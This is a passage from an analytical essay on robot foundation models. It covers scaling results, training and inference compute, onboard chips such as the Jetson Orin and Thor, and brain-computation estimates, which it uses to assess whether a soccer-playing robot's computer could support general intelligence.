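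This would count against the resource claim if the large network's work were reasoning, but much of it is processing images. An instruction such as "carry the bowls to the counter" comes to fewer than ten tokens, so nearly all of the 100 tokens come from the camera. But each token takes so much arithmetic because the network has 7 billion connections, and it presumably needs most of those for its knowledge of language and everyday objects. The detector on the Tsinghua soccer robot uses only 11 million connections to find balls. The large network also has to work out which object belongs in a desert, so neither "perception" nor "reasoning" describes its work well.

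Movement in the narrow sense still takes little computing. The network that balances and coordinates the whole body uses about twice as much as the whole-body planner for walking and less than a five-hundredth as much as the large network. But the network that guides the hands by sight uses about 160 times as much computing as the balance network, and several times as much as the whole Tsinghua soccer robot.

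### What happens when robot models grow

Language models improve fairly predictably as developers add connections, data and training compute. Sartor and Thompson's *Neural Scaling Laws for Embodied AI* (2024), which pooled results from 198 papers, was the first attempt to measure the same relationship for general-purpose robot models. Companies have since run their own experiments.

The most detailed evidence on model size is in Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, from November 2025. The company trained models of several sizes on 270,000 hours of recordings of people handling objects in homes, warehouses and workplaces. It then measured how well each predicted the next action in a long task that none had seen. The model with 1 billion connections soon stopped improving despite further training, while those with 6 and 7 billion kept improving.

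Generalist AI also varied the amount of data. It trained copies of a model on different portions of the recordings, then trained each copy further on 16 groups of tasks, from building with Lego to packing fast food. More of the general data reduced the error in all 16. The error followed a power law,

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α,

where D is the number of recorded movements and D_c and α are constants for the task. Every doubling of the data therefore cuts the error by the same percentage. If α were 0.2, for example, each doubling would cut it by 13%, and halving the error would take 32 times as much data. Error in predicting actions is not the same as failure at a task, but in blind tests on real robots, models with more general training also succeeded more often.

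The company takes the stalled small model as support for the resource claim. Language models had stalled in the same way at around 10 million connections, a hundredth of the size, so physical skill seems to need more computing than abstract reasoning. This is weak evidence, because the size at which a model stops absorbing data depends on the amount and variety of its data. The small language models that stalled also could not reason at anything like a human level. Chiam and colleagues put most leading robot models at 5 to 14 billion connections, while the leading language models have passed a trillion. The experiment does suggest that handling many kinds of object takes a far larger network than walking or kicking does.

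In April 2026 Generalist AI announced a successor, GEN-1, with half a million hours of recordings from devices that people wore while working. None came from robots. The company then gave the model about one hour of robot data for each task:

| Task | No general training | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

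The first two columns of results make the fairest comparison, because they differ only in whether the model had the general training. GEN-1 had more data and more computing, but also new training methods, including reinforcement learning, so the last column doesn't show the effect of scale alone. Generalist AI says GEN-1 did not reach 99% on every task it tried.

Results from two larger companies also suggest that robot models improve with more training data. Xiaomi (2026) trained models on 100,000 hours of recordings from more than 1,700 kinds of scene and found that the error in predicted actions fell steadily as data and model size grew. Nvidia's GR00T 2, presented in November 2026, predicts upcoming camera images as well as the robot's actions, so it can learn from ordinary video of people. Yi (2026) reports in the Chinese outlet Huxiu that GR00T 2's average progress through 72 real-robot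 tasks rose from 50% to 70% as Nvidia added more human video.

### Unfamiliar objects and rooms

High scores on practised tasks are weak evidence of how well a robot would do in an unfamiliar home. In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) reviewed demonstrations from across the field and concluded that the main bottleneck was coping with new objects, places and tasks. Most demonstrations showed a robot doing the task it had trained for in the place where it had trained. Of the household tasks they examined, only folding laundry and tidying had worked in unseen homes with new objects.

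Later results are better, though still well short of what a person can do. Nvidia tested GR00T 2 on 50 tasks the robot had never performed. According to Yi, it succeeded 40% of the time with no demonstration and 95% of the time after five demonstrations of each task, which amounted to less than three minutes of data. Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes a model that can learn a short, simple task from one example with no further training. IoT Tech News reports an average success rate of 59% over ten tasks.

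Changing the surroundings can undo much of the gain. Le Fil Robotique's *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) describes an open model that learned from 50,000 hours of human video. After further training on robot data, the model succeeded in 92% of simulated trials in tidy scenes like those it was trained on, but only 69% when the scenes varied at random. Figure's latest system is also meant to handle unfamiliar homes and objects, a goal that Fox (2026), in *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots*, calls the "holy grail" of robotics.

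### Training compute

Robot models use far less training compute than language models. Epoch AI estimated both up to mid-2025:

| Model | Date | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Helix, for humanoids | February 2025 | 8.8 × 10^22 |
| GR00T-N1.5, for humanoids | June 2025 | 5.8 × 10^23 |
| Cosmos video model, adapted to control a robot | June 2025 | 1.4 × 10^24 |
| GPT-4, a language model | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
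| Grok 4, a language model | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 |

Grok 4 used about 860 times as much training compute as GR00T-N1.5. Epoch AI's figure of 1% is higher because it compares the general trends, not the single largest models. Both comparisons understate the gap in robot-specific training, because they include all the training of any vision-language model that the developers started from. Epoch AI estimates that robot-specific training used about 10^23 FLOP for GR00T-N1.5, a sixth of the model's total and the largest such effort Epoch AI found.

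But the estimates leave out the computing used to produce training data. Nvidia generated data for an earlier version of GR00T with its Cosmos video models. The largest of these took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, twenty times as much as that version of GR00T.

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading robot models grew about 4.5-fold a year from 2018 to 2025. It puts the growth for leading language models at about fivefold a year since 2020, so robot models were not catching up. By August 2025, the fitted trend for robot models had reached about the amount of compute Google used to train its PaLM language model in 2022.

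The gap looks less serious when GR00T-N1.5's training is compared with a brain. At Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 operations a second, a child's brain performs about 2 × 10^23 operations in its first seven years, less than half of what GR00T-N1.5 used in training. No robot running GR00T-N1.5 had a seven-year-old's manual skill, so either its training used computation much less efficiently than a brain does or it lacked something else.

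### Brooks on touch

Rodney Brooks thinks touch is what robots lack. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argues that in the great successes of learning from data, such as recognising speech, labelling images and producing text, engineers had first put the data into a form suited to human senses or language. Speech programs split sound into frequency bands, using techniques from telephone engineering that keep what a listener needs. Image networks copy part of the layout of an animal's visual cortex. Language models start from writing, which people invented to store and send speech. No comparable technology exists for recording touch and playing it back, so nobody knows how to prepare touch data for a learning program.

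Brooks then argues that skilled hands depend on touch. Each human fingertip has about 1,000 touch receptors. In a Swedish laboratory, a woman took seven seconds to pick a match out of a box and light it. With her fingertips numbed, she took four times as long and dropped or fumbled several matches, although she could still see. A video of her hands would record where her fingers went but not how hard they pressed. Remote control is little better, because the operator feels almost nothing of what the robot touches.

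Brooks also doubts that the programs learn the right thing. Most learn to link what the robot senses now directly to what it does now, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. He expects profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away. His own company makes wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investors, but his argument doesn't depend on that.

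The best reply so far came from Physical Intelligence, a company that trains robots by remote control. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson, a colleague of Brooks, proposed fifteen household challenges for humanoids, which Brooks cited as things any eight-year-old can do. Holson expected them to take years. Physical Intelligence completed eleven within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*.

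*Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes tests of Physical Intelligence's robots, which had simple two-fingered grippers and relied on cameras. The tasks included unlocking a door with a key, making a peanut butter sandwich and washing a greasy pan, and most took less than nine hours of new data. On average, the robots succeeded in 52% of attempts and got 72% of the way through a task. A standard vision-language model trained on the same tasks, but without the earlier robot training, never succeeded and got 9% of the way through. General experience of moving a robot therefore carried over to new tasks, even without a sense of touch.

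Physical Intelligence attributes Moravec's paradox to a shortage of data. People write a lot about mathematics online, but they don't post detailed instructions for moving an arm while scrubbing a pan, because they already know how and couldn't put it into words.

Brooks seems to have been too pessimistic about what robots can do without touch, but the robots do fumble, much like the woman with numb fingertips who eventually lit her match. Rivière and Denain estimate that the robot with the key was about five times slower than a person, and they found no sign that it could open a different lock. Brooks's argument would predict roughly this kind of slow, partial success, though it could have other causes, such as clumsy grippers.

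The industry has also moved closer to Brooks's view. He had singled out Figure for planning to train its robots on video alone. Figure's Helix 02 has fingertip sensors that can detect a weight of three grams, and the company says that these and new cameras in the palms let the robot pick out a single pill or push exactly 5 millilitres from a syringe. Generalist AI attributes the slow, awkward movements in remote-control recordings partly to the operators' inability to feel forces.

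### A child's seven years

In their November 2026 survey, Zhang and Deng argue that a seven-year-old needs little experience compared with robots. The robots' million recorded movements came from dozens of machines, while the child learned to open drawers, catch a flying toy and play the piano in one body. Since the child "never saw more than seven years of data", they conclude that scale alone can't explain why the child does better.

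If each of the million recordings lasts 10 to 30 seconds, they total between 2,800 and 8,300 hours. A child who is awake for 13 hours a day has more experience than that by the age of seven, about 33,000 hours.

The comparison works better with newer models. GR00T 2 learned from about 403,000 hours of first-person video, twelve times as long as the child had been awake, and still failed at most new tasks without a demonstration. That supports Zhang and Deng, but not conclusively, because an hour of video is so different from an hour of the child's experience. Unlike a network that learns from video, the child feels every object, knows what movement caused each result, and can try again when something goes wrong.

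Zhang and Deng's own explanation is that the nervous system is better organised for learning. It breaks an unfamiliar task into familiar pieces, such as reaching, grasping and pulling, and checks by touch that each has worked before starting the next. If an object starts to slip, a reflex tightens the grip within a tenth of a second, before the person could see the slip. A child also keeps learning every day, while a robot's training usually stops once it is put into use. Zhang and Deng propose designs based on these ideas as hypotheses, and nobody has yet tested them together in one robot.

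### Which shortage matters most

Training compute is the least plausible bottleneck. Epoch AI pointed out that developers such as Google and Nvidia could afford to use much more of it. The scaling studies show that larger models trained for longer do better, but only with enough data.

Computing power limits how fast the largest models can run. DreamZero, an Nvidia model with 14 billion connections, chooses its actions by generating video of what should happen next. Chiam and colleagues report that it needs two data-centre chips to produce about seven updates a second. Together, these chips have about twenty times the computing power of a Jetson Thor, the best chip made for robots. On a Jetson Thor, the model would produce roughly one update every three seconds. *Enabling the Robotic Revolution*, an analysis of DreamZero and two smaller models, finds that smooth and responsive dexterity needs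 substantially more processing speed, memory bandwidth and power efficiency than current onboard systems have. General-purpose language models are slower still. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can control a robot arm, but Yi reports that it takes more than 18 seconds per decision.

Developers can get around this limit by running the model outside the robot. Physical Intelligence runs its newer model on a single data-centre chip, and could presumably rent a second if that were enough to make the robot reliable. Models are still growing. *Startup Releases 50-Billion-Parameter Physical General Foundation Model For Instant Robot Intelligence* (Koetsier, 2026) describes one several times the size of DreamZero, and HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* reports that Amazon has a model with 62 billion connections running on 500 robots. But the Foundation for American Innovation's *How Frontier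 AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026) argues that smaller vision-language models are already good enough for the jobs they do in robots, such as interpreting commands. Outside computing also weakens the link between skill and onboard computing power that the soccer argument relies on, since a skilful robot might have very little computing power in its own body.

Better sensors and hands would help with some tasks regardless of the software. Physical Intelligence's robot could not turn a shirt the right way out because its gripper was too wide for the sleeve. It could peel an orange only with a metal tool, which Holson's rules forbid. Touch probably matters most for speed and for work that the hand hides from the camera.

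The evidence is strongest for data. Generalist AI said in 2025 that robotics was "no longer limited by data", since it was collecting 10,000 hours a week, but its own power law shows performance still improving as data is added. The company also found that the quality and variety of data mattered more than volume. In the clearest case, less than three minutes of demonstrations per task raised GR00T 2's success rate from 40% to 95%, and the robot didn't need a faster computer to use them.

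## Comparing a soccer robot's computer with the needs of general intelligence

The Tsinghua soccer robot's programs use only a small part of its onboard computer, a Jetson AGX Orin. That computer already has the computing power of a human brain, by Moravec's estimate of 10^14 operations a second. The conclusion of the soccer argument could therefore be true of this robot even if the reasoning is wrong.

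### What the chips can do

*NVIDIA Jetson AGX Orin Series* (Karumbunathan, 2022) gives the manufacturer's figures for the Orin. NVIDIA sells the Orin's successor, the Jetson Thor, in a $3,499 kit for robot developers, and makes a much larger chip, the NVIDIA Rubin, for data centres. The table includes speed, memory and memory bandwidth, which is the amount of data the processor can read from memory each second.

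| Computer | Advertised operations per second | 8-bit operations actually performed per second | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson AGX Orin | 2.75 × 10^14 | 1.4 × 10^14 | 64 GB | 205 GB/s |
| Jetson Thor (T5000) | 2.07 × 10^15 | 5.2 × 10^14 | 128 GB | 273 GB/s |
| Rubin | 5 × 10^16 | 1.75 × 10^16 | 288 GB | 19,200 GB/s |
| Human brain (Moravec) | 10^14 | – | 100,000 GB | – |

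These are all peak speeds, and the advertised ones count operations on very short numbers. The Orin's advertised speed is for 8-bit numbers, which can take 256 values, and those of the other two chips are for 4-bit numbers, which can take only 16. At the standard precision of 32 bits, the Orin does 5.3 × 10^12 operations a second, about a fiftieth of its advertised speed. The 8-bit speed is still meaningful because many neural networks lose little accuracy when developers round their weights (the strengths of their connections) to 8 bits.

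NVIDIA's advertised speeds also count multiplications by zero that the chips can skip when two out of every four weights in a network are zero. A network without this pattern runs at half the advertised speed. The Orin's total also combines 1.7 × 10^14 from a graphics processor with 1.05 × 10^14 from two accelerators whose circuits are fixed for one family of neural networks, used mainly on images. Moravec's 10^14 was for a computer that could run any program.

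Even if a chip actually performed 10^14 operations a second, that speed alone would not make it equal to a brain. At its advertised speed, the Orin has the computing power of almost three brains by Moravec's estimate, about a quarter of one by Carlsmith's central estimate, and less than 1/300 of one at the top of Carlsmith's range. Moravec also assumed very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of a thousand neurons do, and nobody has written such programs for most of the brain.

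The comparison is very different for memory. The Orin has about 1/1,600 of the 100 terabytes that Moravec estimated for the brain, and a single Rubin chip has about 1/350. By Moravec's rule of one megabyte per MIPS, a computer with the Orin's advertised speed should have 275 terabytes. But he also noted that video processors and the controllers of fast aircraft have many MIPS for each megabyte, and a robot's computer does much the same work.

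Moravec didn't estimate the brain's memory bandwidth, but Carlsmith's figures allow a rough guess. If 10^14 synapses each receive 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, and a computer has to read one byte for every spike, it needs to read 10 to 100 terabytes a second, or 50 to 500 times the Orin's bandwidth. The brain doesn't have to move this data because each synapse stores its strength where it uses it.

### Running a language model on a robot

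Language models can do a wider range of cognitive tasks than any other programs, so they are a good test of which of these quantities limits reasoning. A language model generates one token at a time, and for each token the processor must read all the weights the model uses, so the number of tokens per second is at most the memory bandwidth divided by the size of those weights.

A model with 27 billion connections takes up about 15 GB if its developer stores each weight in four to five bits. On the Orin, the limit is

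200 GB per second ÷ 15 GB per token = about 13 tokens per second.

People speak at three or four tokens a second, so the robot is easily fast enough to hold a conversation. Hard problems would take it much longer, because models solve them by writing out long chains of reasoning. At the robot's speed, 10,000 tokens take about 13 minutes. Ten million tokens, roughly what one of OpenAI's October mathematics results may have taken, would need nine days instead of three hours.

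The Orin's processor spends nearly all its time waiting for data rather than doing arithmetic. At two operations per connection, generating 13 tokens a second takes 7 × 10^11 operations a second, about 1/400 of the advertised speed. The Thor has 7.5 times the Orin's advertised speed but only a third more bandwidth, so its limit is about 18 tokens a second. In July 2026, NVIDIA announced a smaller version, the T3000, with the same bandwidth as the large Thor but about 40% of the arithmetic speed. The company expects it to run language models about as well as the large Thor.

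A computer can get around the limit by using one reading of the weights to serve several conversations at once. This is presumably why a model with 32 billion connections produced 17 tokens a second on the Orin and 79 on the Thor in NVIDIA's tests, with up to eight requests running together. A small model can also predict the next few tokens and let the large one check them all in a single reading. Some models use only a few of their weights for each token. One that uses 3 billion of its 30 billion connections at a time produced 77 tokens a second on the Orin in the same tests. But inefficient software can keep a computer well below the limit, as Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond* found.

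### What models of that size can do

Models that fit in 15 GB became much better in 2026. In *Qwen 3.6 27B is the sweet spot for local development*, Migdał (2026) calls this Chinese model the first he has run on his own computer that "actually makes sense as a general intelligence". It could write programs on a good laptop. It also did well at writing under strict constraints, a task that had required one of the most expensive models a year earlier.

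Ellis (2026), who owns a small software company, was more cautious in *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool*. He reported that a graphics card for running Qwen models paid for itself within two or three months, but he still would not run them unsupervised, because their output included made-up facts and sometimes repeated endlessly. These faults were worst when he compressed the models to fit a cheaper card. A robot could have the same problem, since the 15 GB model is already compressed. At 16 bits per weight, it takes 54 GB, so it would barely fit in the Orin's memory and could produce fewer than four tokens a second.

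Compressing a model further makes it faster but can damage it. Bartlett (2026), in *A 27B for your 12 GB card. It lost one field*, tested a version of a newer Qwen model compressed to 7.2 GB. It ran 1.8 times as fast as the ordinary compressed version, but its score on a sorting task fell from 19 to 12 out of 47. Using fewer weights at a time also has risks. Inkling 2 Mini, which uses about 3 billion of its 26 billion weights for each token, beat the newer Qwen on most published coding tests. But it ranked lower in the first independent test of real coding work because it read the code without changing any files, according to Botmonster Tech's *Can Inkling 2 Mini replace Qwen 27B for local coding?* (2026).

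In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best models able to run on one gaming card matched the leading models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the gap in real use might be longer, since developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests. *How far behind are open models?* supports this warning for downloadable models of all sizes, which it found were 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. By Epoch AI's measure, the best downloadable models trailed by an average of four months in early 2026, but the largest of these would not fit in a robot, because a model with a trillion weights takes about 500 GB even at 4 bits per weight.

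If the gap for small models has stayed the same, a robot with an Orin could run a model about as good on tests as the leading ones of late 2025 or early 2026. Such a model would not have general intelligence, since it would need constant supervision and sometimes get stuck repeating a sentence, and a person with those problems could not hold most jobs. But the hardware may not be the reason. The Orin went on sale in 2022, and the programs it can run have improved enormously since then on the same chip. If small models continue to trail the leading ones by less than a year, then by the end of 2027 the same computer will be able to run a model that matches today's leading models on many tests.

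The robot's soccer programs and this language model happen to need about the same amount of arithmetic, 7 × 10^11 operations a second, but their memory needs differ. The robot's detector and policy together have about 15 million weights, which take up 31 MB at 16 bits each, or about 1/500 of the space the language model needs. The detector also reuses each weight many times across an image, while the language model uses each of its weights once per token and then has to read it again for the next one. A computer just good enough for this robot's soccer could do the language model's arithmetic but would have far too little memory to run it.

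### The cost of learning to reason

The difference in training is much larger. The Tsinghua policy took at most 10^19 operations to train. If a model with 27 billion connections learned from 30 trillion tokens, at the usual six operations per connection per token, its training took

6 × 2.7 × 10^10 × 3 × 10^13 = about 5 × 10^24 operations,

or half a million times as many. Leading models take more still. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, released in July 2025, was 5 × 10^26 operations, or 50 million times the soccer policy. Training compute for leading models had been growing about fivefold a year, so those of late 2026 may have used several times more than Grok 4.

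At standard precision, the robot's own Orin computer could have done the 10^19 operations of training for kicking in about three weeks. It would need more than 100,000 years to do as many operations as Grok 4's training, even at its 8-bit speed. A data centre with 40,000 Rubin chips, the number NVIDIA expects to run on 100 megawatts, could do them in under a month if it reached a third of its peak speed.

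The soccer argument still holds, because a robot can copy skills that another computer has learned. But general intelligence includes learning new tasks, so copied skills aren't enough. Erdil estimates that a human brain does about 10^24 operations in thirty years. The Orin would take about 230 years to do as many at its 8-bit speed, so it could not learn as fast as a person without outside help or a better method than the brain's.

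### Step 1 at each standard of play

Step 1 of the argument assumes that playing soccer takes most of the computation that a human brain devotes to sensing and moving. This is false if playing soccer only means finding a ball and kicking it. The T1 does that with less than 1/400 of that brain computation, assuming Carlsmith's central estimate for the whole brain and that a third of it goes to sensing and moving.

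No robot has reached the amateur standard, so nobody has measured how much computing it requires. One could test step 1 by putting an Orin in a robot with a good enough body and having it play against ordinary adults. A third of Carlsmith's central estimate is about 3 × 10^14 operations a second, and the Orin does less than half of that at 8 bits. If the robot matched the adults without outside computing, step 1 would be wrong at that estimate. The match would not test step 1 if Moravec's estimate of 10^14 is right, because a third of that is well within the Orin's capacity.

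Amateur play might also require a lot of computing to anticipate other people. The robot's computer would then be powerful enough for some reasoning, but not because seeing and moving require a lot of computing.

Deep Blue's victory over the world chess champion is a reason to think that robots might beat the World Cup winners with less computing than the winners themselves use. Deep Blue's chips chose moves at a rate equal to 3 million MIPS, but Moravec estimated its general-purpose power at only 1,000 MIPS, so almost none of its computing power was available for anything except chess.

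A specialised soccer system would have some advantages too. It could practise against itself for thousands of simulated years. If its robots ran faster than any defender, they could recover from wrong guesses about the defender's movements, so they would not need to predict opponents as well as people do. Robots can also exchange exact positions by radio. RoboCup already limits some of these advantages. Wang and colleagues report that the 2025 rules banned sensors better than human senses, such as lidar, which measures distances with a laser. A stricter rule that also limited the robots' speed and strength would make tactics that rely on physical superiority less likely to work.

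Human opponents would look for weaknesses in the robots' play, and a narrow program can have surprising ones. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur Go player, beat one of the best Go programs in 14 of 15 games with a tactic that another program had found by probing it. A World Cup team could look for a similar weakness in recordings of earlier matches and during the ninety minutes of play. A robot team might need some general ability to notice when an opponent was exploiting a weakness and to change its own tactics.

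I think a specialised system with modest computing power could probably play soccer at the top level if robots were allowed better bodies than people have. It is much less clear whether it could do so with a human-like body.

If such a system won, step 1 would fail at the top standard too. Objecting that the system did not play as people do would make the argument depend on how a robot works inside, and winning matches would no longer be evidence about its computing power.

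### What animals do with smaller brains

Animals are further evidence that agile movement needs only a small part of a human brain's computing power. A dog can chase a bouncing ball over rough grass and catch it in the air, with a brain about a twentieth the size of a person's. Moravec rated a housefly's 100,000 neurons at 100 MIPS, or 10^8 operations a second, which is less than the Tsinghua policy uses. A dog can't aim a shot or follow a team's plan, so the comparison doesn't settle how much computing power soccer needs, but it suggests that running, balancing and tracking a ball are not the parts that need a lot of it.

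In the 1998 exchange with Hanson and other commentators, Moravec argued that scale matters by asking whether a mouse, with a brain 1,000 times smaller than a person's, could achieve human intelligence. Presumably it could not, whatever programs its brain ran. By Carlsmith's central estimate, a brain that size does about 10^12 operations a second, close to what the T1 uses. Yet a mouse runs, climbs and recovers its balance much better than the T1 does. If a brain that small can control movement so well but can't support human thought, then skilled movement, such as playing soccer, is poor evidence that a robot has enough computing power for general intelligence.

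Chimpanzees are a harder case to interpret. They can swing through trees and strip a twig to fish for termites, and their brains are about a third the size of ours. Yet even chimpanzees taught to sign don't form sentences as a young child does. So an animal can perceive and move very well, and have a brain with a great deal of computing power, without reasoning as humans do.

A defender of the soccer argument can accept this, because the argument is only about hardware and a factor of three is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates. The human and chimpanzee lines separated roughly six million years ago, and a threefold increase in brain size, along with changes in how the brain develops, was enough to produce mathematics and law. This fits step 3, the claim that reasoning adds little on top of sensing and moving. But nobody can load a different program into a chimpanzee's brain,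 so we can't tell whether it lacks the computing power for human reasoning or only the right organisation.

### Whether reasoning adds little

Step 3 holds only if step 1 does, because it depends on how much computing is already needed for sensing and moving. The model behind OpenAI's October mathematics results used very roughly 2 × 10^14 operations a second. That would add about two-thirds to the 3 × 10^14 that a person may use for sensing and moving, which is not enough to undermine the argument. But it would increase the 7 × 10^11 that the T1 uses almost 300-fold. If robots can play soccer with much less computing than people use, then reasoning is the larger part of what a general-purpose robot needs.

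Defenders of step 3 could still argue that reasoning can't exist without a body's perception and movement. Arvind Narayanan's doubt that reasoning is a separate skill is consistent with this argument. Ma and Shrikanth Narayanan (2026) disagree in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*. By grounding they mean that symbols get their meaning from consistent links to something outside them. Embodiment means being present in physical space. A body provides grounding, but they argue that other things can too.

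They define intelligence as having four abilities and ask whether each needs a body:

- Motivation requires a way to rank some situations as better than others. The ranking has to come from something outside the symbols, but a person's feedback can supply it.
- Prediction does not even need grounding, since language models learned to predict text from text alone.
- Understanding causes requires acting and observing the result. The surroundings must follow consistent rules, but they can be digital.
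- Learning from experience requires a measure of success and a way to improve on it, which programs already have in games such as chess and Go.

One hypothetical example is a language model that has to earn money online. It writes and sells software, keeps notes in files, and compares how well different kinds of work pay. A human helper transfers money and passes checks meant to keep out bots, but contributes no ideas.

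Ma and Narayanan concede that physical intuition may need a body, but say that intelligence does not need physical intuition. Their conclusion depends heavily on how they define intelligence, because someone who thinks intelligence requires a body would not accept a list of abilities that leaves out physical understanding. The conclusion is harder to accept if general intelligence means being able to do all the cognitive tasks that people can do, since these include judging whether a shelf will hold or working out how a machine has jammed.

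Their argument is strongest for mathematics. The proof checker Lean is a digital environment with consistent rules, where a program can try a step and check whether it works. In January 2026 they conceded that artificial intelligence would probably arise first in machines with bodies, because a rich and consistent digital world is so hard to build. Since then, models without bodies have proved famous theorems while robots still struggle with laundry, so they now seem to have conceded too much.

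This undermines step 3 but does not show that the Orin is too weak for general intelligence. Step 2, that sensing and moving make up a large share of the brain's computation, is still plausible if a third counts as large, but it doesn't help the argument because step 1 fails. On step 4, the robot's computer may well be able to run a general intelligence if someone wrote the right program. The evidence for this comes from the chip's specifications and the language models it can run, and the goals the robot scores in soccer add almost nothing to it.

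If Booster replaced the Orin with a cheaper chip that had 4 GB of memory and could do a few trillion operations a second, the T1 would probably play just as well, but the 15 GB language model would no longer fit. According to NVIDIA, the humanoid makers UBTech and Agile Robots have already cut their programs' memory use by up to 15 GB so that they could replace the 64 GB Orin with the cheaper 32 GB version.
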